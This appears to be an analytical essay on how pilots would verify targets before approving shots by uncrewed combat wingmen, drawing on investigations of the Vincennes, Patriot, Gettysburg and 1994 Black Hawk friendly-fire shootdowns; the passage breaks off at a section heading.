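In July 2026 the YFQ-44A fired at a track that Anduril's software had received. According to Breaking Defense, Air Force officials also expect the aircraft to serve as "missile trucks", carrying missiles for targets that other aircraft find. In that role, the pilot could approve a shot at a target that neither the fighter nor the wingman has detected.

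The pilot sees the track and its label, usually without the evidence behind the label. The pilot can send an IFF query towards the target or ask a controller for a declaration. But if the controller assigned the label or is looking at the same track, the answer "hostile" gives the pilot no new evidence. The pilot would learn more by asking which sensor identified the aircraft, and when.

The pilot can also wait until the fighter's or the wingman's radar can detect the target. A radar contact in the expected place confirms the target's position, but its identity remains untested until the aircraft replies to a query or the radar obtains a signature. A pilot in a hurry could easily take the contact as confirmation of both.

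The table shows which mistakes about a friendly aircraft a pilot could discover before approving the shot.

| Cause of the mistake | Fighter's sensors hold the target | Only the wingman's sensors hold it | Network track only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another unit failed to query the friend, whose transponder works | The fighter's query exposes it | The fighter's query may expose it | The fighter's query may expose it |
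| The software merged the friend and an enemy into one track | The fighter's radar may separate them | Hidden unless the wingman sends more than the track | Hidden |
| Two tracks swapped labels some minutes ago | The pilot can identify the aircraft again | The wingman can identify it again, but the pilot sees only the result | Hidden unless the friend answers a query |
| The friend is a new type, missing from a signature library that everyone shares, and its transponder has failed | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
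| The friend is of a type the enemy also flies, and its transponder has failed | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

Someone could catch the mistakes in the last two rows only if they knew that a friendly aircraft should be in that place. A controller might know this if the aircraft's crew had reported damage by radio.

### What the wingman's software shows the pilot

Whatever the wingman detects has to pass through its software before the pilot can use it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) describes two kinds. Flight-autonomy software handles takeoff, landing and the planned route. Mission-autonomy software turns a pilot's basic directions into more complex actions. Collins Aerospace's version, Sidekick, controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent commands. Shield AI's version is called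 Hivemind.

The display pilots will use is probably not settled yet. In June 2026 the Air Force selected Anduril, Shield AI and Collins for the next phase of the software programme and planned to evaluate their products over the following year, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026).

Accounts of the flights so far mostly describe the orders that pilots send to the wingman. In February 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter used a cockpit interface to order an MQ-20 to fly patrols and take on "threat engagement tasks" (AviationPros, *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22*, 2026). That October, another F-22 pilot gave high-level orders to a YFQ-44A, whose software carried them out in real time (Stassis, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, 2026). The exercise included simulated combat tasks,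 but the Air Force did not disclose what they were or which autonomy software the aircraft used (Airforce Technology, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). None of these accounts describes what evidence of a target's identity, if any, the wingman sent back to the pilot.

In a trial at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two uncrewed XQ-58s in a simulated beyond-visual-range fight, mainly to study the pilots' workload and situational awareness. According to Aerospace America (2026), the testers made recommendations on the cockpit interface, including how to display the autonomy's "intent and status". Such a display would help a pilot see what the wingman was about to do, but it would not necessarily show why the wingman's software considered a contact hostile.

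Cantwell (2026) reports in *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* that pilots first demanded as much information and control as possible, then asked for less data as practice, especially in simulators, gave them confidence. Less data leaves a pilot more attention for other tasks. But practice mostly builds confidence in behaviour that pilots can observe, such as keeping a safe distance. It would show them how far to trust a hostile label only if the exercises included mislabelled aircraft and the instructors revealed the mistakes afterwards. A display could show the label as a simple symbol and let the pilot open the evidence behind it with one touch.

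### One approval per shot, or limits set in advance

American officials' descriptions of approval suggest that operators decide on each target. According to Aerospace America, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, who works on the programme at the Air Force's Air Combat Command, said that autonomy can identify threats and recommend engagements, but operators still confirm that a target is hostile and authorize the release. Major Trent McMullen, who leads the Eglin tests, said that his team requires the software to request permission even before a simulated shot. In the July test, an operator assigned the YFQ-44A to one track.

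The U.S. Air Force has not published what its "pilot-defined parameters" may include, and a "threat engagement task" could be limited to one aircraft or cover a whole area. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* describes the YFQ-44A as designed to be semi-autonomous, which would fit either kind of task. The tests suggest that pilots are more likely to approve each shot separately for now, but no public rule requires it.

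A pilot who approves one track at a time can at least query that aircraft or ask about it, while a pilot who sets limits in advance can check only the area, the time and the criteria for identifying an enemy. The pilot could keep a veto over each shot, but would then have to notice the target and use the veto before the missile launched.

### What a human wingman could add

In a flight of two crewed fighters, the second aircraft adds a person as well as a radar. A human wingman ordered to shoot can ask what the target is, report a friendly reply that the leader missed, refuse, or call off the attack. The wingman may also know something that no display shows, for example that a damaged friendly aircraft is expected to return along the same route.

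Crewed fighters do not always benefit from this second opinion, because their pilots also fire at long range on a controller's declaration or another unit's track, as the F-15E pilot did over Utah. If the leader and the wingman see the same network track, the wingman can object but may have no evidence for the objection.

Some of what the second crew does could also be automated. Suppose leaders wrongly order ten shots at friendly aircraft. In four cases, the friend's transponder works but the leader's interrogator has failed. In the other six, the transponder is broken. A human wingman with a working interrogator could stop the first four shots, and might stop a fifth by remembering that a friendly aircraft was damaged. An uncrewed wingman could stop the same four if it sent its own query and blocked the launch after a friendly reply. It could stop the fifth only if someone had entered the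 damaged aircraft's route into its computer.

The public accounts of the American wingmen do not mention an interrogator or a rule of this kind. McMullen's software sends the human a request for permission, which the human can refuse, but it is unclear from the accounts whether the machine can flag the human's choice of target as doubtful.

Air Force officers want the software to explain its decisions after a flight. McMullen told the same forum that building trust will require the ability to question the software, as instructors question pilots in a debriefing. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit at Nellis develops ways to use the wingmen, wants those explanations in "pilot language", according to Cantwell. Such a debriefing could prevent a later mistake, but the pilot approving a shot would need a much shorter explanation before the launch.

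### Sixty-seven seconds

All these checks take time. The time available is

t = (R₁ − R₂) / v,

where R₁ is the distance at which the track appears, R₂ is the distance at which the shot is due, and v is the closing speed. Suppose the target and the wingman are closing at 600 metres per second, the track appears at 100 kilometres, and the wingman has to fire by 60 kilometres. The pilot has 40 kilometres of closing distance, or about 67 seconds. If four targets need separate approvals, that leaves about 17 seconds for each.

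The following times for one target are also invented.

| Task | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the track and find it on the display | 5 |
| Send an IFF query and read the result | 4 |
| Ask a controller and wait for the answer | 12 |
| Receive and study an image from the wingman | 8 |
| Look for friendly aircraft or airline routes nearby | 6 |
| Decide and send the approval | 5 |
| Total | 40 |

A pilot can complete all six tasks for one target and have 27 seconds left to fly the fighter and watch for other threats. For four targets, the full list takes 160 seconds, or 80 without the controller and the image, and both are longer than the time available. The pilot can fit all four in by only finding each track, sending an IFF query and approving the shot, which takes 56 seconds in total. But then the only new evidence about each target is whether it replied to the query.

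Checking the four targets as a group saves some time. If the pilot calls the controller once and looks once for friendly traffic, then finds, queries and approves each target separately, the total is 74 seconds, seven more than the pilot has. The pilot must also assume that the controller's answer applies to all four targets. If one of them is a friendly fighter chasing the other three, a missile approved on that assumption could kill the friendly pilot.

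How much the pilot can check also depends on the cockpit layout. During an F-22 flight in October 2025, the pilot controlled an MQ-20 with a tablet, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. The F-22 has one seat, so using the tablet leaves the pilot less time to fly and watch the fighter's own displays. An F-15E has a second crew member who could do the checking. The operator aboard the Wedgetail at Woomera did not have to fly the aircraft.

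Pilots can gain time by detecting targets earlier or firing later. If the track appeared at 150 kilometres, the same pilot would have 150 seconds, or about 37 for each of four targets. Waiting another 20 seconds to fire would bring the target 12 kilometres closer to the wingman, but a fighter flying 40 kilometres behind the wingman would still be about 88 kilometres from the target. An air force willing to risk the uncrewed aircraft could give its pilot this extra time without putting the fighter in the same danger.

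Commanders may prefer to save time by asking less of the pilot. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that as combat speeds up, people may come to see the human as a bottleneck and try to reduce the human's role. In this example, one approval for all four targets, or permission set in advance, would solve the timing problem by removing the pilot's checks.

### What can still change after launch

Suppose the missile averages 1,000 metres per second and the target keeps approaching at 300. A missile fired from 60 kilometres reaches it after about 46 seconds. If the missile switches on its own radar 15 kilometres from the target, an aircraft can send it corrections for about 35 seconds, and the missile homes by itself for the last 12.

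Those corrections normally update the target's position. If the pilot learns after 20 seconds that the target is friendly, an aircraft could stop sending them, but the missile would continue towards the position predicted from the last update. A fighter that turned sharply might be several kilometres from there when the missile's radar came on. An airliner on a steady course would be almost exactly at the predicted position, so stopping the updates would do little to save it. Sending a false position might steer the missile safely away, if the system allowed it and no other aircraft was there.

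The American air defence order "hold fire" includes destroying missiles already in flight, which is possible only if they can receive a self-destruct command. Range staff ended the flight of the F-15EX's test missile after judging the shot a success, but test missiles often carry special equipment for this, so the test does not show that a combat AIM-120 can be stopped in flight. The Air Force has not said whether a pilot could abort a missile fired by an uncrewed wingman, or which aircraft would send the missile corrections.

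A controller could also warn the target by radio. A friendly pilot who heard the warning in time might turn away or switch on a silent transponder. The transponder would help only if someone could still redirect the missile, because the missile itself does not check for a friendly reply. If the wingman has orders to fire at three more targets, the approving pilot can still cancel those launches as long as the link to the wingman works.

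## What went wrong when crews fired on what their systems showed?

Soldiers and sailors have already approved missile shots based on what a display showed, with about as little time as the pilot in the last example. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and in 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed a second. People decided to fire each time, and the investigations show how they came to misidentify their targets.

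### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus A300 service to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's airliners shared with its fighters. The airliner was heading towards the ship, whose radar detected it 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away. About seven minutes later, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

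The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, and comments from two senior reviewers, General George Crist of US Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty's team could compare the crew's version with the tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

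| | The ship's message later that day | The ship's tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Military transponder code | Mode II, code 1100 | None |
| Altitude just before the missiles hit | 7,800 feet, descending | About 13,000 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |

The first public account repeated some of the crew's errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor. Investigators might never have corrected these errors without the tapes.

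About three minutes into the flight, the ship's identification supervisor wrongly announced that the airliner was an F-14. He had seen a reply in the military Mode II with code 1100 on a separate transponder indicator, and US intelligence had linked this code to Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was answering in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft share, and Airbus had never delivered an A300 that could answer in Mode II.

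Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had attached another aircraft's reply to the airliner. When the supervisor selected the track, he also set a range gate, the zone from which the indicator accepted replies. The gate did not move with the aircraft, and he left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. At 300 knots, an aircraft flies 7.5 nautical miles (14 kilometres) in that time. A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered from inside the gate, and the weather that day could have carried its signal unusually far over the sea. Aegis, which matched replies to tracks automatically, recorded only Mode III from the airliner, and another operator who repeated the query got the same result.

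The crew also had correct altitude data. According to Fogarty, the reports to the captain were right until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer passing updates over the ship's voice circuit, began to report that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing.

Fogarty thought the coordinator might have read out only the range, which others took for altitude, or might have confused the two numbers. This is plausible because the range was falling from 15 to 9 nautical miles, and the same numbers would have made sense as altitudes in thousands of feet. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of an attack unconsciously distorts new information to fit. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner passed through that altitude only as it fell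 after the missiles had hit it.

Track numbers may also have caused confusion. Vincennes first assigned the airliner the number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, reported it as 4131, and Vincennes's computer correctly matched the two tracks and kept the second number. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester assigned 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away. An operator on Vincennes then called up 4474 for five seconds, when the strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots.

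Fogarty found no track crossover, because the data link never assigned 4131 to two aircraft at once. A human mistake with the old number is still plausible, because the 445 knots in the ship's message is close to the other aircraft's speed and well above the airliner's. However, nothing in Fogarty's timeline shows that such a mistake affected the decision to fire.

Some of the crew had reason to think the contact was an airliner. The task force had sent its ships a timetable that included Flight 655, and the identification supervisor checked a schedule when the track appeared, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. The aircraft was inside its 20-nautical-mile-wide airway, but Vincennes's display showed the airway as a single line, and Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre. About three minutes before the shot, an officer jumped up and said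 "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

The crew of Sides assessed the contact more accurately, through better judgement or better luck. Two of its operators decided from the transponder code and altitude that the contact was an airliner, and its captain concluded that it was no threat to his ship. Fogarty's timeline records no message passing either opinion to Vincennes.

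Rogers was mostly following the gun battle. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment off the desks. His large displays could not show altitude, so he relied on his air-defence adviser, who relied on the coordinator. Crist pointed out that the adviser could have seen the climb by glancing at the console in front of him. Rogers had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes, and Crist estimated that he had under a minute to decide. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar.

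The task force commander, a more senior officer, had also agreed to the shot. The Vincennes crew told him that an F-14 was approaching and asked whether he concurred, and he did, provided that they warned the aircraft first. He was aboard a ship in Bahrain whose data link was not working, and he had no time to verify the identification, so his approval added no new evidence about the aircraft.

The crew also took the lack of a reply to their warnings as a sign of hostility. They broadcast some warnings on a military frequency, which airliners do not normally answer, and others on the international distress frequency. The distress-frequency warnings gave a course and speed but did not name the flight, so a pilot might not have known which aircraft the ship meant. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to be listening. The lack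 of a fighter radar signal delayed Rogers, but he knew an F-14 could attack with its radar off.

All three senior officers considered Rogers's decision reasonable given what he had been told, but they disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the data in his combat system, he might not have fired. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that either the false code or the false descent had changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

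If Crowe was right, better displays alone would not have saved the airliner. The rules of engagement normally required positive identification before a shot, but made an exception for an aircraft that showed hostile intent. Ships were also under a separate order to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Rogers therefore started by presuming that the aircraft was dangerous, and needed evidence to conclude otherwise.

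The reviewers asked for changes to both the equipment and the procedures. Crowe recommended that designers rework the displays for fast decisions and consider showing on the large displays whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also wanted a senior air-defence officer to confirm or reject important reports, particularly just before a shot. Crist said he would correct the order about tracks from Iran, and suggested that the Navy include the effects of stress in battle simulations.

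The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named a Commander Lustig as the officer the Pentagon faulted for passing on information without adequately checking it. Another copy of the US Department of Defense's report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), includes an instruction to withdraw an administrative censure, but the censured person's name is missing.

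The American military was investigating itself, and it did not have the airliner's flight recorder. Crowe mainly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly towards a gun battle. Fogarty also found that Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during that battle. The ship's tapes are the strongest evidence because they contradict the Navy's own crew.

### Patriot batteries, March and April 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew members. The Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the British board of inquiry.

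The Patriot crew read their display correctly, but the display was wrong. They were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's transmissions. The missile seemed to be coming straight at them. The computer had classified the track partly by its flight profile, using criteria that were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

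An invented example shows how much the criteria matter. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past a battery for every real anti-radiation missile, and 5 per cent of them fail to answer an IFF query. If one friendly aircraft in 200 matches the flight criteria, five will match, and on average 0.25 of those will also fail to answer. Friendly aircraft account for 0.25 of every 1.25 missile symbols, or 20 per cent. If the criteria are narrower and match only one friendly aircraft in 2,000, the share falls to about 2 per cent. If the enemy has no such missiles, every symbol is a false alarm under either set of criteria.

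The battery queried the Tornado and got no answer. But according to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot already used the lack of an IFF response as one of the characteristics for identifying a hostile missile. A crew member who took the missing response as confirmation that the symbol was correct would have counted the same evidence twice.

The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the crew did not know about. Ground staff had tested the encrypted Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that produced no cockpit warning. The crew could use the procedures for returning with a broken transponder only if they knew it was broken.

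The battery could query in Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board considered the missing codes a contributory factor. However, if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

Other evidence suggested that the aircraft was friendly. The Tornado was flying at the published speed and height for a return to Ali Al Salem, although the planners had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought seeing it would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly.

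The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide on their own whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognizing false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the symbol had been correct. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery was following its self-defence rules when it misidentified the aircraft.

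On 2 April another Patriot engagement killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and criticized the unreliable Mode 4, the lack of a shared air picture, and largely automatic operation that suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so even one wrongful Patriot shootdown per 20,000 sorties would mean about two lost aircraft.

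John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot crews after the shootdowns. He argued that the Army had asked soldiers to supervise an automatic system without giving them the expertise to recognize its mistakes. A soldier who has practised only the steps of an engagement can follow the approval procedure correctly and still have no basis for doubting the symbol on the screen.

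The British board made 12 recommendations, including more research into Tornado transponder failures and closer coordination between airspace planners and users. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a controller after takeoff, and that the cockpit warning should work for every kind of failure. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was implementing the recommendations. These changes would make a friendly aircraft less likely to fail to respond to IFF, but Britain could not change Patriot's classification criteria itself, so the board could only ask British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did.

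### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. The group's ships and aircraft had spent several hours defending it against drones and cruise missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi forces, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*. Gettysburg's crew then mistook two returning Super Hornets for cruise missiles and fired at both. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, Air Force Times reported.

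The Navy released its investigation a year later. In its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), it blamed too little training together, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up and correcting each other) on the cruiser. The summary omits the equipment faults, which TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes, quoting the full report at length.

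Before the shots, the ship's system had marked the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The IFF equipment intermittently showed old data, failed to display Mode 5 replies, or failed to match its data with the network that combined the ships' and aircraft's radar tracks. The sailors on watch did not know it was malfunctioning, so they had no reason to discount a missing reply.

Link 16 could have carried the jets' PPLI messages, but it had performed poorly for weeks and failed completely from about 6 pm to just after 9 pm, Greenwich time. That outage ended more than two hours before the shots at 11:25 pm, but the investigators also listed a problem with PPLI messages among the ship's deficiencies. The accounts in TWZ and Air Force Times do not establish which messages were missing when the captain decided to fire.

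Gettysburg had reduced the coverage of its main radar so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar on an E-2D Hawkeye, the carrier's airborne early warning aircraft, was also having problems. Observers on the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, so any aircraft still approaching would look like an enemy, and the missing friendly replies would seem consistent with that.

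The strike group had information that could have stopped the firing. At about the time of the first shot, its lawyer noticed friendly tracks where others had reported a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to TWZ, calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Almost five minutes passed before the officer in charge of the group's watch ordered the firing to stop, long after the second missile had missed.

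Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, decided to fire. Neither TWZ nor Air Force Times reports how long he had to decide. The investigators concluded that the decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. TWZ quotes them as calling it "neither responsible nor prudent", although the wording differs between press reports. They also acknowledged that he had a poor grasp of the situation, partly for reasons beyond his control, and that his team could not help him regain it.

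Hodges's crew had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that night's raid on Yemen. Hodges was surprised that some of the strike aircraft had switched to defending the ships, and called his superiors to voice concern. A crew that had worked with the air wing for longer might have known better which aircraft were still in the air, even with the equipment failing.

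The Navy judged Hodges by a stricter standard than it had applied to Rogers. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted prudently on information "available to and used by" him, and so accepted his reliance on a false report. The Gettysburg investigators compared Hodges's decision with all the information available to him. Rogers's decision would have been harder to defend under that test, since his own ship's computer showed the airliner climbing.

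Hodges lost his command in January 2025. A Navy officer told TWZ that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and another said the IFF problem affected other ships besides Gettysburg. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted he had failed to assess the combined risk from the strike group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency. The public version of the report leaves out many of its conclusions, so it is hard to judge whether the repairs cover every contributing fault.

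### Wrong, misread and missing information

The evidence misled these crews in different ways, and each calls for a different check.

| Evidence | What the equipment provided | How the crew took it | What could have exposed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner's altitude, Vincennes | A correct climb | As a descent | Another person reading the console |
| Mode II reply, Vincennes | Probably a real reply from another aircraft | As the airliner's reply | The replies that Aegis had matched to the track |
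| Missile symbol, Patriot | A wrong classification | As correct | The wider air picture, or a change in flight path |
| IFF query, Patriot | No reply, because of a fault in the Tornado | Probably as support for the symbol | An earlier IFF check with a controller |
| Friendly identification, Gettysburg | Missing or unreliable data | As a sign that the contacts were not friendly | A visible warning that the equipment was faulty |

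A second person looking at the same display could have corrected the altitude error on Vincennes. That would not have helped the Tornado, because everyone in the Patriot crew would have seen the same missile symbol. The crew needed information from outside the system, or a reason to wait. On Gettysburg, the most useful information might have been about the equipment. A display showing "IFF unavailable" would at least have stopped the crew from reading the missing replies as evidence.

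A pilot who receives only the label "hostile" from an uncrewed wingman would be in the same position as the Patriot crew. If the wingman's interrogator fails, the pilot needs to see that it failed, not just that no friendly reply arrived.

The comparison has limits, because these crews believed they were about to be attacked. A Patriot crew that waits may die if the missile is real. A fighter pilot behind an uncrewed wingman may be able to wait at less risk, unless the target is also attacking the fighter or something it protects. But the pilot also has to fly an aircraft, and does not have a room full of colleagues who might notice a mistake.

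Holding fire can also be fatal. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to defend the ship against an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. Commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules that stressed their right to fire first when an aircraft showed hostile intent. Rogers knew of the Stark attack, and Fogarty listed it among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire.

These cases also cannot show how often crews are wrong to trust their systems. Investigators rarely reconstruct a successful interception second by second, so if a crew misheard an altitude but still destroyed a real missile, the mistake might never come to light. Air Force Times reports that Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy units more than 200 times by the time of the Gettysburg shootdown. But calculating an error rate would require knowing how many contacts the crews fired at, how many they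 correctly left alone, and what each contact turned out to be.

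## What went wrong when pilots could see the aircraft themselves?

The crews of Vincennes, the Patriot batteries and Gettysburg never saw the aircraft they fired at. Pilots still identify aircraft by eye when electronic identification fails, but seeing the target does not always prevent a mistake. In 1994 two American fighter pilots flew past two American helicopters, looked at them and shot both down. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti pilot may have shot down three American F-15Es from close enough to see them.

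### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq, 14 April 1994

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies enforced a no-fly zone over northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. Fighters searched the zone by radar each day, and no other aircraft was supposed to enter before them. When two US Air Force F-15s arrived to do this on 14 April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were already inside, carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. The F-15 pilots mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, which are Soviet-designed attack helicopters, and destroyed each with a single missile, killing all 26 people aboard.

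An Air Force accident board took testimony from 137 witnesses in six weeks. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, later interviewed more than 160 people about the board's work and what followed. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) accepts the board's overall explanation but corrects it on the IFF codes and on who could have stopped the attack.

The F-15 pilots did not know the helicopters were there. The day's air tasking order listed the Black Hawks' flights "as required", without times, because their schedules were uncertain. A fuller copy of the same report, GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, reprints the opinion of the board's president, who wrote that other crews normally learned the helicopters' routes and times only when controllers aboard the AWACS radar aircraft relayed them by radio.

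### The missing IFF replies

The board's president partly blamed a wrong code. Aircraft used one Mode 1 code outside the no-fly zone and another inside it. The Black Hawks still had the outside code set, while the F-15s queried them with the inside one. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely kept the outside code in the zone and that nobody had told them this was a mistake.

However, the helicopters' wrong Mode 1 code does not explain why the F-15s displayed no replies from them in Mode 1 or Mode 2. An Air Force task force studied the settings that the lead F-15 pilot said he had used and found that, on some attempts, his equipment should have displayed any reply in either mode, whatever the code. The helicopters were also transmitting the correct Mode 2 code, and the AWACS received their replies in both modes.

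Neither the board nor GAO could explain why the pilots got no lasting reply on the encrypted Mode 4. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot stated that his first query had brought a positive Mode 4 response. Nine days later he told the board that the response had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to a fault in the system. Tests found nothing wrong with his interrogator, although the wingman's could not display Mode 4 signals from the test equipment. One helicopter's transponder had burned, and a laboratory could not establish whether the other had been fully working.

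If that one-second response was genuine, it was the best evidence either pilot had. It could also have been a glitch, as the pilot thought, but it was still a good reason to ask the controllers whether any friendly aircraft were nearby.

### What the controllers knew

The AWACS crew knew that the Black Hawks had taken off from Zakhu, a town inside the zone, and were flying east. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 77656*, an entry in a user-edited database, one controller had acknowledged their route and destinations. At 10:22 the lead F-15 pilot told a different controller, on a different frequency, about a slow, low-flying contact 40 miles (64 kilometres) away. The helicopter crews could not hear the fighters, so they could not tell the pilots who they were.

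The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS, but nobody told them about the Black Hawks. The helicopters' IFF replies began to reach the AWACS about seven minutes before the shootdown, intermittently for three minutes and then continuously for two. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the consoles for the crew to tell them apart, so the controllers had their best chance to recognize the contacts before the F-15s arrived.

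The AWACS also carried an officer who represented the air commander and could order fighters to break off an attack. GAO found that he had this authority, although the board had repeated as fact a former commander's claim that he did not. The rules required pilots to report to him if they intercepted an unidentified aircraft, which was meant to slow events down and give commanders time to check. The two pilots did not call him. He overheard them but did not intervene because he did not think they had committed themselves to an attack. He testified that the speed of the engagement surprised him.

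One sentence from a controller could have changed how the pilots interpreted what they saw. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 90 per cent of Hinds and 10 per cent of Black Hawks look like Hinds at a glance, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. A pilot who believes that nine in ten helicopters in the area are Iraqi would be 99 per cent sure that a helicopter that looks like a Hind is Iraqi. A pilot who has just heard that two Black Hawks are nearby might put the chance of an Iraqi helicopter at one in ten before looking, and would be only 50 per cent sure after the same glance.

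### Three or four seconds

The F-15 pilots failed to identify the helicopters electronically, so each made one pass to look at them. The lead pilot told GAO that he was worried about ground fire, flying into the ground and enemy aircraft. He stayed high as long as he could, then dropped down for a look that lasted "between 3 and 4 seconds". The wingman looked for two or three seconds, from farther away.

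The Black Hawks carried fuel tanks on stub wings, and a Hind has similar wings for weapons. Both pilots said they had not recognized the difference. The board had a film crew record an F-15 approaching a Black Hawk at various heights and distances. It concluded that the pilots probably could not have seen the helicopters' markings on the passes they flew.

Markings are hard to read because they are small. Ten arcminutes is a reasonable apparent size for recognizing a shape, and a marking half a metre wide appears that large only within about 170 metres. A fighter closing at 200 metres per second covers that distance in less than a second. The outline of a helicopter 15 metres long reaches the same apparent size at about five kilometres. A pilot therefore has far longer to judge an aircraft's type than its nationality, and has to infer the nationality from the type if the markings are unreadable.

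The lead pilot said that he saw no Iraqi flag on the helicopters and that they did nothing hostile. He assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, although he acknowledged to GAO that Hinds there could have been Syrian or Iranian.

The pilots could have looked again, because the helicopters were flying away from the Kurdish security zone and threatened nobody. The mission director, who supervised the flights from the ground, said that the fighters had time to return to Turkish airspace, refuel and come back before the helicopters could leave the no-fly zone. The wingman told GAO that, in hindsight, "We should have taken another pass". The overall commander of the operation suspected that the pilots had rushed because of rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had scored the operation's only air-to-air victory. Two F-16s were due to arrive 10 to 15 minutes later, but the commander's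 suspicion is hard to verify.

### "Tally two"

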